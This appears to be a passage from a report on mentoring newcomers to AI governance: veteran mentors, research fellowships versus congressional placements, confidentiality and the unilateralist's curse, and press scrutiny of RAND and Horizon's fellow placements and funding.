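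Some people have gone in the other direction, joining ELBI's biosecurity program while already working at AI organizations. Its class lists include Luca Righetti of GovAI (2026) and Jake Pencharz of Britain's AI Safety Institute (2025). The lists give fellows' employers but not whom they supervise. Still, they suggest that AI governance supervisors could learn part-time from an older field, as an alternative to recruiting its veterans.

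No job title on Scoville's selected list mentions AI. There is little public information on veterans of these fields who now supervise AI governance fellows. Some senior people become fellows themselves, as former Army official Yvette Bourcicot did at IAPS.

### Attempts to recruit senior people

In autumn 2026, GovAI advertised for a talent program manager to develop routes into the field for people its fellowships don't suit, including senior professionals. The manager might try out a senior visitor program in the first year, but the advertisement does not specify whether visitors would supervise fellows.

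An older program for senior visitors shows what GovAI would need to decide. The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds, began offering senior fellowships to scholars, policymakers and journalists in 1987. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed the program in 2008. Their *Views of Former Fellows* draws on replies from 116 of the 184 former fellows they contacted, out of 246 in total. The fellows rated the program highly, and most thought ten months was about the right length for a fellowship.

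Although the fellowship was open to practitioners, most fellows were academics. GovAI could easily end up with mostly academics too if it selected visitors by their research proposals. The assessors also learned little about whether fellows' work had served American foreign policy, partly because the institute lacked the data. They recommended reviewing each fellowship midway, interviewing fellows when they left, and tracking their work and careers afterwards. If GovAI wants visitors to mentor, it could also ask each of its own fellows what the visitor changed in a draft.

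### Obstacles

Veterans of these fields have to learn enough about AI to recognize when their experience no longer applies. GovAI's US AI Policy Program, an eight-week part-time course, takes professionals from national security, law, economics and public policy. It is meant for people exploring AI governance, but it could also prepare mentors. Fellows can teach their mentors as well. William Hartung, who has worked on nuclear issues for more than four decades, describes learning from younger colleagues to pay more attention to the human consequences of nuclear weapons (Faines and Hartung, *Throwing Arms Control a Lifeline (Through Mentorship)*).

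Some veterans doubt the more extreme claims about AI. Shaw and colleagues describe a gap between people who fear that AI could cause human extinction and people who ask whether it could help a weak group build a weapon. They think much of the practical work lies in between. A former licensing officer can teach license review without settling that dispute. But some AI safety employers screen candidates for familiarity with the community's events and vocabulary, which would exclude many of these veterans. A program has less reason to apply that test to someone who mentors two hours a week than to a permanent employee.

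Pay affects recruitment differently from field to field. AI companies can outbid nonprofits and are hiring security experts from what Shaw and colleagues call a shallow pool. In nuclear nonprofits, Faines and Hartung report that promising people leave because there are too few reasonably paid jobs. AI governance organizations could hire some of them, but Faines and Hartung also warn that mentoring in arms control is already "far short" of what that field needs. Having these people mentor part-time would take less from arms control than having them move permanently.

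### Dissent and unsuitable analogies

The best argument for recruiting mentors from outside AI governance is that they can disagree more freely. Many people in the field passed through the same few fellowships, and a fellow who hopes for a job in it may hesitate to call a popular proposal unworkable. A retired official who doesn't need a reference has less reason to hesitate. But N Square's interviewees saw danger in challenging their own field's norms, so some veterans may have learned to keep quiet. Others may bring habits of secrecy, which Hatz's review links to poorer deliberation.

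The main worry is that mentors from other fields will apply a familiar analogy too confidently. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole because most of its uses are not weapons, but the label comes naturally to people with Cold War experience. A mentor who accepts it may steer a fellow toward proposing a treaty that nobody could verify, or toward treating every Chinese advance as a military threat.

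Using more than one analogy can help. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, combined features of a nuclear arms race and a patent race. In their model, investing in safety could increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, a result that neither a weapons expert nor a patent lawyer would necessarily have expected.

Neustadt and May's routine of listing likenesses and differences would be a good first exercise for a veteran and a fellow. If the veteran proposes an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the fellow could list the differences, starting with the fact that model weights, unlike uranium, can be sent over the internet.

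## First-hand accounts of research training and policy apprenticeship

People who train newcomers to AI governance disagree about whether to teach them to analyze proposals before they try to get any adopted, or to send them straight to an office where people draft and pass laws. No study appears to have compared the two orders, so both sides rely on essays by people who lead or fund the field and on accounts by people who took one route or the other.

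### Whose accounts get published

Programs publish many of the first-hand accounts themselves, and a program that is recruiting has little reason to publish an account from someone who learned nothing. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, and its *Alumni outcomes* has testimonials from twelve of them, all favorable. TechCongress publishes articles by its alumni about daily life in Congress.

People whose attempts failed also have less reason to write. Many have moved to another field, and a future employer might find the post. Green (2024), in *My circuitous, undirected path to an EA job*, praises the researcher Johannes Haushofer for publishing a "CV of failures", because readers who see only successes get a poor idea of which actions lead to which outcomes. Even a frank collection of fellows' accounts would leave out most applicants, because they weren't accepted. The accounts can show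 what people did and who corrected them, but they can't be used to estimate a newcomer's chances.

### The case for analysis first

The oldest argument for analysis is that policy mistakes are hard to undo. Flynn, who in 2017 wanted most policy work to wait, pointed out that it is difficult to pass the opposite of a law you have just lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

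Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* uses the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad for society in the long run. To see why this matters to a funder, suppose a proposal has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Research that raised the chance of a good result to 80 percent would triple the expected value to 6 before any lobbying began. It might also show that the proposal was harmful and should be dropped.

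By 2021, Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues. They agreed on very little, and they disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

A second argument is that research trains the people who do it. Dafoe, who then directed GovAI, estimated in a 2020 essay that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the finished product, such as the researchers' competence, their credibility, and the training of junior staff. He expected any detailed plan for the international control of AI to fail if it was written many years ahead, but he thought the people who wrote it would understand the problem better and could adapt when the time came.

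Dafoe's example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. It depended on technical details, espionage and the personalities of a few officials, which nobody could have planned for. Dafoe concluded that a field needs experts who can adapt what they know and who have trusted access to the people in power. A research fellowship can help researchers learn to adapt their knowledge, but trusted access usually comes from working near people in power.

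None of these writers told newcomers to stay out of government. Flynn advised them to look for influential jobs there while the research caught up. Muehlhauser went further and recommended that most people who wanted to study AI strategy first work in a relevant part of government or at a leading AI company, ideally both. Believing that the field should do its analysis before its advocacy is therefore compatible with advising a particular newcomer to start in government or at an AI company.

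### What has changed since

In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (April 2023), Muehlhauser listed twelve goals that seemed likely to help and wrote that "much has changed" in the two years since the earlier, more doubtful post. Legislatures have since passed laws on advanced AI, which weakens the case for waiting. Other people will write the bills if those worried about AI's risks stay away until they have settled their strategy.

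Newcomers still need to weigh proposals. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, warns that some proposals look great at first but become confusing when someone traces their effects through a scenario. In 2017, newcomers had to study broad questions, such as whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, but today they can practice on an actual bill by working out who would have to do what and asking a staffer whether the answer is right.

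### The case for apprenticeship first

The main argument for apprenticeship is that the field has more ideas than people who can turn them into law. The Center for AI Policy advocated strict federal AI legislation until it closed in 2025. Its former executive director estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, though another former employee thought five to one was more realistic. The former director also listed eleven proposals from academic researchers that nobody had drafted in any detail.

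The ratio depends heavily on who counts as an advocate. The director excluded think tank researchers in Washington, arguing that writing about policy options takes different skills from persuading people to adopt one. But many of those researchers also brief congressional staff. A lack of advocates also doesn't explain every neglected proposal, since some may be bad ideas and others may not yet have the political conditions they need.

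Still, turning an idea into a usable proposal takes work that most research fellowships give little practice in. The director guessed that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so someone else has to work out which agency should enforce a proposal and what existing law it would change.

One newcomer, who had spent six months applying to fellowships without success, counted more than 20 full-time AI safety training programs in 2025 and found only three for people who did not want to be researchers. The newcomer argued that selecting for research ability keeps out people who would be better at other work. In a hypothetical example, a program might reject someone who is better than 94 percent of people at research, even though that person is better than 99 percent at advocacy. GovAI has since added a track for people seeking jobs outside research.

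Some experienced managers disagreed with part of this argument. One had trained technical people to manage others but thought a manager without technical training could never learn enough to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed. He or she had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff, and all of them dropped out. Their point applies best to people who will lead technical teams. Someone who negotiates amendments needs to know when to call an expert, which is probably easier to learn.

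### What happened at the Center for AI Policy

The center's own history is mixed evidence for apprenticeship. In two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including one that expanded the powers of a safety office. But a former employee admitted that nobody really knows how much the center achieved.

The organization closed because it ran out of money. Its director suspected that funders preferred research because of their own backgrounds, and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 people with political experience among the staff of five major funders. The count relied mostly on online profiles, and people with some experience of each kind counted partly toward each total. The director had also just failed to raise money for advocacy, so had reason to think funders undervalued it.

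The former employee gave more weight to the center's mistakes. It had hired too quickly and lacked important skills, including technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Political experience did not make up for missing technical knowledge or settle what the center should ask Congress to do.

The director's experience is better evidence for apprenticeship. Despite degrees in political science and law and internships with a senator and the Justice Department, the director regularly deferred to employees who had each worked on Capitol Hill for at least ten years. The director also worried that funders were taking political advice from first-time congressional fellows. An intern who has seen Congress only when the parties share power may not be able to predict what it will do when one party controls everything, which suggests that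 a one-year placement is only the start of an apprenticeship.

### Nine weeks on liability law

*My reflections on doing a research fellowship* recounts nine weeks that a fellow with a legal background spent in early 2025 at Pivotal, a research fellowship in London. The fellow studied how the law, particularly in Britain, might hold AI companies liable for harm. Three or four preferred mentors were unavailable, and the fellow found a mentor only shortly before the fellowship began.

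The fellow spent the first three weeks narrowing the question. The fellow sent outside experts documents that took 15 to 20 minutes to read, then took their comments to a weekly meeting with the mentor. The research manager did not know the subject but checked whether the plan and schedule were still workable.

From weeks three to six, the fellow circulated rough drafts and joined sessions in which three fellows at a time presented their work for criticism. Readers without legal training had trouble following the argument, so the fellow had to explain liability law more clearly. The fellow spent the last three weeks finishing the paper.

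The fellow later regretted concentrating so hard on the paper. They had put off job applications because they thought a finished paper would make them a better candidate, and had written little about current events such as British AI policy. They advised others to decide who they are writing for before choosing a format, since a memo to members of Parliament might be more useful than a paper.

The fellow received a lot of feedback, nearly all of it from people judging whether the argument was sound and clear. The account doesn't mention any official who had to decide whether to act on the argument.

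### Three fellows in the Senate

Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent 2025 in the office of Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. She writes in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* that most of the work followed the calendar of the Senate Commerce Committee, which held a hearing or a markup (a session to amend and vote on bills) almost every week. For each one the senator planned to attend, Nickelson and her colleagues spent two to five days on a memo. They researched the subject and the witnesses, met interest groups, checked what the senator had said before, and condensed their findings into a few pages. Then they wrote questions that the senator could ask and the witness could answer within five minutes.

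News often upset these plans. A flood in New Mexico once made Nickelson rewrite hearing questions while she was brushing her teeth. Feedback could be just as sudden. One question she had helped write caused an uproar on Twitter, which showed that people had noticed it but not whether it was good.

Crystal Grant, a geneticist, joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's oversight staff in summer 2020. In *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, she recalls being nervous about her lack of policy experience. She chose oversight, which means investigating agencies and companies, because Warren's party was in the minority and a bill would have needed 60 votes. The three bills she did work on were never introduced, but letters were more effective. By her account, the office's research led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to correct a miscalculation of COVID-19 death risk for people of color.

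In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) describes the path of one bill. Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for Senator Mark Kelly, who commented on them and set priorities. One idea became a bill directing the Secretary of Commerce to develop a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI, which Kelly and Republican Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 30 July 2024. Wagstaff was due to stay in Washington only through August, according to Oregon State University, and so learned how to get a bill introduced but left before the harder work of getting it passed. A House version followed in September, and senators reintroduced the bill in May 2025, combined with another on AI education.

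None of the three says much about what they lacked, perhaps partly because Nickelson and Grant were writing for the program that had placed them. A former Stanford fellow is more direct in Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*. She had useful knowledge before her placement but "didn't know how to translate it to the public sector", and learned how only through experience.

Fellows' impressions of politics also depend on which part of the work they see. An engineer who worked for Luján wrote in IEEE-USA InSight that there was "stunningly little electoral politics" in how the office developed policy. Grant spent days working out which members would support a proposal. Both accounts can be right, since an office can ignore campaign donors and still need to know whether a proposal has the votes.

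### A career change that ended without a job

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by someone who had worked as a software developer in Montreal for about five years. In 2023, tired of coding and worried about AI, they decided to help machine learning researchers and policymakers understand each other. The developer enrolled in a Canadian master's program in international affairs because many people doing interesting policy work had been through it.

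One student wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises. No one on the faculty knew much about AI, so the supervisor asked the student to find an outside expert to help assess it. Every couple of weeks, the student emailed summaries of AI safety research to a senior official who had asked for them. The student also did a summer internship in government.

After graduating in October 2025, they applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, including jobs advertised only internally. They also applied to organizations linked to an international report on AI safety. They got no interviews and gave up a year after the internship ended.

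Looking back, the former student named a lack of "hard policy experience" as one cause. They had no good answer to an application question about the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. They had also assumed that jobs would exist because the need was obvious, but few were open in Canada, and public spending cuts were likely.

The feedback they received was friendly but misleading. Officials and researchers had told them they sounded extremely well qualified, but none had to decide whether to hire them. A mentor who had recently recruited for such a job could have read one of the applications and explained how it compared with the others.

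The former student does not expect to regret the attempt, which reminded them what it was like to be good at something. Their case fits neither side of the dispute well. They had already studied policy, written a thesis and worked briefly in government, so it is not obvious that a little more analysis or another short internship would have helped. A longer placement might have given them the experience employers wanted, but they would have needed to be accepted for one first.

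### Which skills carry over

Nickelson, Grant and Wagstaff all had scientific or technical training before they worked in the Senate, so their accounts can't show that newcomers do well in an office without first learning to analyze. They do suggest that the training need not come from an AI governance fellowship.

Grant credits her doctorate with teaching her to spot problems in a study and suggest remedies. Nickelson's technical background helped her ask lobbyists questions that showed when their company was not really trying to solve a problem. The Pivotal fellow's practice in explaining liability to non-lawyers would probably help in an office too. But researchers are used to choosing a question and spending months on it, and they have to give up both habits when an event such as a flood changes the next day's hearing.

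Working in a policy office can also improve research. Serena Booth advised the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats before becoming a computer science professor at Brown University. Her *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* argues that American law regulates AI more than is commonly believed. A 1974 law requires lenders to explain why they turned down a loan application, and Booth argues that this effectively rules out deep learning systems, whose decisions are hard to explain. She also found that two of the seven federal financial regulators lack the power to examine and regulate the technology companies that serve the firms they oversee. A researcher who knew neither fact might propose a new law on explanations and miss the more urgent gap in a regulator's powers.

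The benefit can last for years. The political scientist Jeremy Gelman spent 2017 in a Senate office, and the experience led to nearly a decade of research on Congress, according to Roll Call's *Where do ‘untraceable’ laws come from* (2025).

Some knowledge is hard to get from outside government and industry. Brundage notes in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy* that people who work there are expected to deal with the newest law or AI model. An outside researcher can choose to do the same, but may see a law's text only after insiders have made the main decisions.

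### Combining the two

Some people have done both. Eoghan Stafford went from GovAI to the same group of AI fellows as Wagstaff in 2023. Claire Dennis took a master's degree in public affairs and studied the United Nations' possible role in AI governance as an ERA fellow. She sought work with the UN and the US government, then became a researcher at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA presents her fellowship as a turning point, but she had already represented her university at a UN climate conference, so she might have done well without it.

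A research fellowship followed by a placement settles part of the dispute. The fellow arrives at the office with knowledge of a subject and some practice in finding weak arguments, then learns how the office uses both. But this order keeps the filter that the unsuccessful applicant complained about, because applicants rejected from the fellowship never reach the office. It also takes well over a year, and the fellow may choose a research question without knowing what officials can do with the answer.

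The reverse order avoids that last problem but exposes the public to more of the newcomer's mistakes, especially if nobody in the host office can check technical work.

Whether to start with research training or a policy apprenticeship probably depends on what the newcomer already knows. Someone with a doctorate in computer science has had years of practice in analysis and would gain more from working in a policy office. A former legislative aide may need a research fellowship to learn which AI policies are worth passing. A recent graduate with neither background could start with a short research project whose readers include a working official. This would take the official a few hours and give the graduate criticism from both research and policy perspectives.

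Two students from the same Stanford master's program spent their summers in different placements. In *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*, Genasci Smith describes working on AI and cybersecurity in Senator John Hickenlooper's office. *On Governing Frontier AI Models*, from the Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the other student's summer at an Oxford research group, spent co-writing two papers and preparing team meetings. The students had similar training but chose their own placements, so any later difference between them might reflect their original interests. A program that offered both placements could make a better comparison by randomly assigning which one each fellow does first. Former staffers and researchers could grade the fellows' memos after each stage without knowing who had done which placement first.

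## Guidance and cases on discretion, confidentiality and reputation

Researchers are used to circulating drafts, naming their sources and claiming credit for ideas. In a policy office, any of these habits can make colleagues stop trusting a newcomer, and some can end the placement. Offices have written rules for some of what staff must keep to themselves, and mentors have to teach the rest.

### Four kinds of confidentiality

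"Confidential" can refer to four different duties, and a newcomer needs to know which one applies because a different person decides in each case.

| Kind | What a fellow may share | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Legal secrecy | Nothing, except with people authorized to receive it | The government or, for a lawyer's advice, the client |
| Office confidentiality | Only what the work requires | The legislator or a senior aide |
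| Chatham House Rule | What people said, but not who said it or who attended | The participants, by agreeing beforehand |
| Voluntary caution | Whatever seems safe | Each person who has the information |

Legal secrecy covers classified information, which the government restricts for national security reasons, and privileged material such as a lawyer's advice to a client. The rules of the House of Representatives require members and employees to take an oath of secrecy before they can see classified information. A mentor cannot waive this duty. If a fellow has no security clearance and their proposal failed because of classified intelligence, a mentor with a clearance may be unable to explain why. Clearances can take more than a year, according to *The US AI policy landscape*.

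Office confidentiality covers more than classified information. The Committee on House Administration's *Model Employee Handbook*, a template for House offices, lists internal strategy, office operations, constituents' personal information and the private lives of staff as examples of confidential information. It lists classified information too, which may be one reason newcomers confuse the two kinds. Under the template, employees may not publish an article or give an interview without approval, and they must not misuse confidential information even after they leave. In the Senate, an employee who discloses an office's confidential business can face dismissal and punishment for contempt, according to a manual the United States Senate printed for the 2007–2008 Congress.

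The House template is less clear about fellows. Its harassment policy expressly covers them, but its confidentiality clause refers to employees. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023), updated in June 2026, counts fellows as committee staff but not as employees, and lets the chair set the terms on which staff work. A fellow should therefore ask for the office's own policy on the first day.

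The Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank, lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else present. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide to the Washington think tank's own events, likewise keeps people's identities confidential but not what they said. Newcomers sometimes think the Rule bans repeating anything. They can also break it without using a name, for instance by quoting "a former official who ran chip licensing". The *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy*, written for congressional offices in 2022, warns that a unique set of facts may be enough to identify a source.

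Voluntary caution applies when no rule forbids publication but the information could help someone do harm. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism, which only four governments are thought to have known. They believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of an important debate. A fellow who finds a way around the export rules on AI chips faces the same choice about whether to publish, on a smaller scale.

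### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines cases where several people can each take the same step alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of the step's value contain errors. Whoever has the most favorable estimate acts first, so a harmful step is more likely than if one person decided for the group. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

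Suppose ten researchers at different organizations find the same gap in an export rule, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

With twenty researchers, it is about 64 percent. Nobody in the example is reckless, since each person judges correctly 19 times out of 20.

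The simplest remedy is for the researchers to talk to one another and vote. The vote would go wrong only if at least six of the ten were wrong, and the probability of that is about three in a million. But they may not know who else has found the gap, and asking around could spread the information. In that case, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person imagine how such a vote would go, or demand a larger benefit before acting. In one version of their model, someone deciding alone should act if the estimated value is above zero, while each of four people should act only if the estimate is more than one standard deviation of their errors above zero.

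These figures assume that the fellows' errors are independent. Ten fellows who learned the same mistaken argument from one mentor would tend to be wrong together. The chance of a disclosure would then be closer to 5 percent, but a vote would do little to prevent it. A comment on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a similar point about a population that takes its opinions from one guru, where counting opinions makes the guru's view look like a broad consensus.

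The post argues that people already conform too much, out of loyalty or fear of punishment, and that many dissenters in history did great good by acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have objected. But they reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included outsiders.

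The curse is a good reason to consult others before publishing something that nobody can take back, but a poor reason to keep quiet about ordinary disagreements. The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, so a think tank that gives every senior researcher a veto will publish too little. If any one of ten reviewers can block a useful paper, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 40 percent chance that someone will block it.

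### Remarks, profiles and records that reached the press

In October 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important White House action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Days later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. That December, Politico published an article on RAND's role in the order.

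In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that he had "openly admitted" RAND's help with the order. The letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), also accused RAND of supporting government censorship of social media. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to name every employee, fellow, researcher, contractor and consultant who had worked on the order or advised anyone in the government about it. Matheny's remark about RAND's success had therefore put junior people at risk of being named.

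Much of the substance was already public. Cruz noted that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress in September 2023, the month before Matheny's remark. Think tanks also routinely advise officials. The remark added a claim of credit, which opponents could use to present the order as RAND's work. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. It is hard to know how much the remark itself harmed RAND, because the reporting on the drafts would probably have drawn criticism anyway.

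Text that an organization deliberately publishes can cause similar trouble. The 2025 Washington Examiner article cited Horizon's profiles of two fellows. One profile credited a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls", and the other described research on such controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct fellows' work. Even if both statements are true, readers may take "supporting" to mean that the fellow personally favored the policy. "Prepared analysis of export controls at the committee's request" would have been safer.

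Routine paperwork can also become news. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used hiring records released under the Freedom of Information Act. The records showed that about five years earlier Matheny, then at the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the public can request records from federal agencies but not from Congress, so a fellow moving from a Senate office to an agency has to adjust to working where records can be requested.

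The best-known recent mistake of this kind came from outside AI policy. In March 2025, National Security Adviser Mike Waltz added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group chat in which senior officials discussed imminent strikes on Yemen. Waltz left the post on 1 May.

### What the written rules leave to mentors

The House template tells staff to treat emails and text messages like phone calls and formal memos, and not to expect privacy on office equipment. It also says that office records belong to the legislator, but it doesn't explain whom to copy on an email. Copying the chief of staff may keep them informed, or it may look like a complaint about the fellow's supervisor. Forwarding a draft bill to a former professor would breach the rules, but asking the professor how other countries define an AI incident probably would not, unless the wording reveals what the office is planning. TechCongress's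 orientation covers the norms and hierarchies of congressional offices, but each office has its own habits, which a fellow can learn only from someone who works there.

Fellows need evidence of their work to get their next job, but in Congress the credit usually goes to the legislator, who also takes the blame. A fellow who tells friends "I wrote the senator's bill" embarrasses the senator and adds to the suspicion that outside sponsors write laws. Before leaving, the fellow can agree with the office on a sentence for a CV, such as "researched consumer AI education for a bill introduced in July".

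Fellows can still write about what they learned. *Mastering the Congressional Meeting* (Kaptchuk, 2018) draws on a summer in Senator Ron Wyden's office to advise technologists and interest groups on how to use meetings with congressional staff. Kaptchuk stated that the views were not the senator's. General advice about meetings helps outsiders without revealing what the office was deciding.

Disagreement with the member or official in charge needs the most tact. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, all White House staff are expected to advance the administration's policies whatever their own views. The House template encourages employees to take job-related concerns to their supervisor, then to the chief of staff or the member, and forbids retaliation. But it treats unreasonable delay in following instructions as grounds for discipline. So a fellow who thinks a bill is harmful should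 object early and in private, preferably with alternative wording. After the decision, the fellow can help with the bill or ask to work on something else. Quietly doing the work badly would deceive the office and leave the objection unheard.

Some newcomers also have to change how they criticize. A research group may welcome blunt criticism in front of everyone, but if a fellow criticizes a legislative director that bluntly in front of a lobbyist, the director may stop inviting them to meetings.

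### The conflict with openness

Researchers publish their reasoning so that strangers can find the mistakes, and discretion removes that check. An adviser who says "people in the administration agree, but I can't say who" is asking listeners to trust a claim they can't test. The evidence on mentorship has the same problem, since Żurek's finding that AI governance employers want experienced political operators rests on unpublished data.

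Confidentiality can also protect mentors from complaints. A fellow who got bad advice or was mistreated may stay silent, either because they think the duty of discretion covers the mentor's conduct or because they may need the mentor's reference. Confidentiality also puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because people who attend private dinners learn which proposals officials take seriously, while an equally able applicant elsewhere has only the published papers.

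Defenders of discretion can reply that officials would say less without it. A staffer who expects to read their doubts about a bill in the news will stop voicing them, and the fellow won't hear them. The Chatham House Rule partly addresses this by letting listeners repeat an argument without identifying the speaker. But readers then can't judge whether the speaker had a stake in the matter, so the Rule works better for ideas that others can check than for factual claims that they can't.

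Another reply is Bostrom and colleagues' slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone can defer to a group's decision not to publish while still arguing inside the group that it is wrong. The comment about the guru similarly concludes that people should think unilaterally and act multilaterally. This works only if dissent isn't penalized, which is hard to guarantee when the person hearing it also writes references.

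Neither reply justifies hiding misconduct. The House template states that its confidentiality policy does not limit anyone's rights under federal law or House rules, including the right to report harassment. House rules forbid retaliation against people who give truthful information to the ethics committee or law enforcement, unless a law or House rule prohibits the disclosure. A fellow who is unsure can ask the committee first, and it keeps all such communications confidential, according to the House Committee on Ethics' *Highlights of the House Ethics Rules* (2026). A mentor should tell fellows this at the start.

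### Tests a mentor can teach

The House template suggests imagining one's words or behavior on the front page of a newspaper and avoiding anything that would cause embarrassment. This test helps with insults and gossip, but Matheny's remark might well have passed it, because a think tank's president has no reason to be ashamed of its influence. A mentor could also suggest asking how an opponent would quote the sentence out of context.

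Before sharing information, a fellow can ask who has the right to release it. If the senator has that right, the fellow's own view of the public interest is not enough to justify releasing it, except where the law protects a report of wrongdoing. If nobody has that right and the information could do harm, the fellow should consult two or three people who are likely to reason differently, describing the problem without the dangerous detail. It may also be safer to tell a specific recipient than the public. For example, the researchers who found the gap in the export rule could tell the agency that enforces it.

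Anyone who asks for secrecy should be able to say what harm disclosure would cause and when the need for secrecy will end. For example, it is reasonable to keep a fallback position from the other party until Thursday's vote. If the concern is that a document would make the program look bad, that is usually a reason to show it to someone outside the program.

Mentors can use ordinary messages to practice discretion with fellows. Suppose a fellow drafts an email to a friend at a think tank: "Got the senator to take our near-miss language. Keep it quiet until the markup." The email reveals the office's strategy, claims credit for the senator's decision, and uses "our" in a way that suggests the fellow works for the think tank. The mentor could ask the fellow to find these problems and then write a version that would do no harm if a reporter saw it. It may be best to send nothing until the committee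 publishes the amendment, and then send the link.

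## Press investigations and counts of political affiliation

There appears to be no survey of the political views of AI governance mentors. The closest available figures cover people in effective altruism (EA) and the offices that host placed fellows. Reporters have also published details about Horizon's funding and staff, mostly while asking whether its fellows serve their host offices or their funders.

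### Surveys and placement counts

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 70 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists leaned left. Their average age was 32, and 69 percent were men. The survey is a poor guide to mentors' politics because the movement has members in many countries, where "left" can mean different things, and many people who supervise policy fellows have no connection with it. The other 30 percent may include centrists, libertarians and people who gave no answer, so a program can't use the survey to estimate how many conservatives it could recruit from the movement.

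Placement counts are slightly more relevant. In 2025, the Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This makes it hard to argue that Horizon serves only Democrats, but it doesn't show that Horizon prefers Republicans. If a coin toss had decided each placement, at least nine of the 15 fellows would have gone to Republican offices about 30 percent of the time.

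Two lists from 2023 are also fairly even between the parties. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, named the offices that took six AI fellows through AAAS. Politico investigated a different group, fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) summarized Politico's findings, including the names of four senators who hosted the fellows.

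| Fellows | Republican offices | Democratic offices | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS AI fellows, September 2023 | 2 (Cassidy, Rounds) | 3 (Heinrich, Kelly, Wyden) | 1 (Senate Banking) |
| Fellows with Open Philanthropy funding, October 2023 | 2 (Rounds, Young) | 2 (Blumenthal, Heinrich) | 2 (House Science, Senate Commerce) |
| Horizon fellows in Congress, 2025 | 9 | 6 | Not listed separately |

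The last two rows may count some of the same people. They also don't measure the fellows' own views, since a Democrat with expertise in chips may be glad to work for a Republican who wants to restrict chip exports. But congressional staffers almost always work for one party, so the counts roughly indicate the politics of the fellows' day-to-day managers. Nobody has published anything comparable for supervisors in research fellowships.

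### Horizon's funding

Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles American tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife.

The next two funders on the list, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them, or 46 percent of the total. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let a donor give money to a charity and later recommend where the charity should send it. The filings list the charity but not the donor. Outsiders therefore can't tell which donors provided nearly half of the money, or check Horizon's statement that its donors span the ideological spectrum.

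Moskovitz's politics are better known. He pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton defeat the Republican nominee in 2016, according to a photo caption on the page that collects the Washington Examiner's stories on effective altruism. But a donor's party need not determine where fellows go, and Horizon's placements in Congress leaned slightly Republican.

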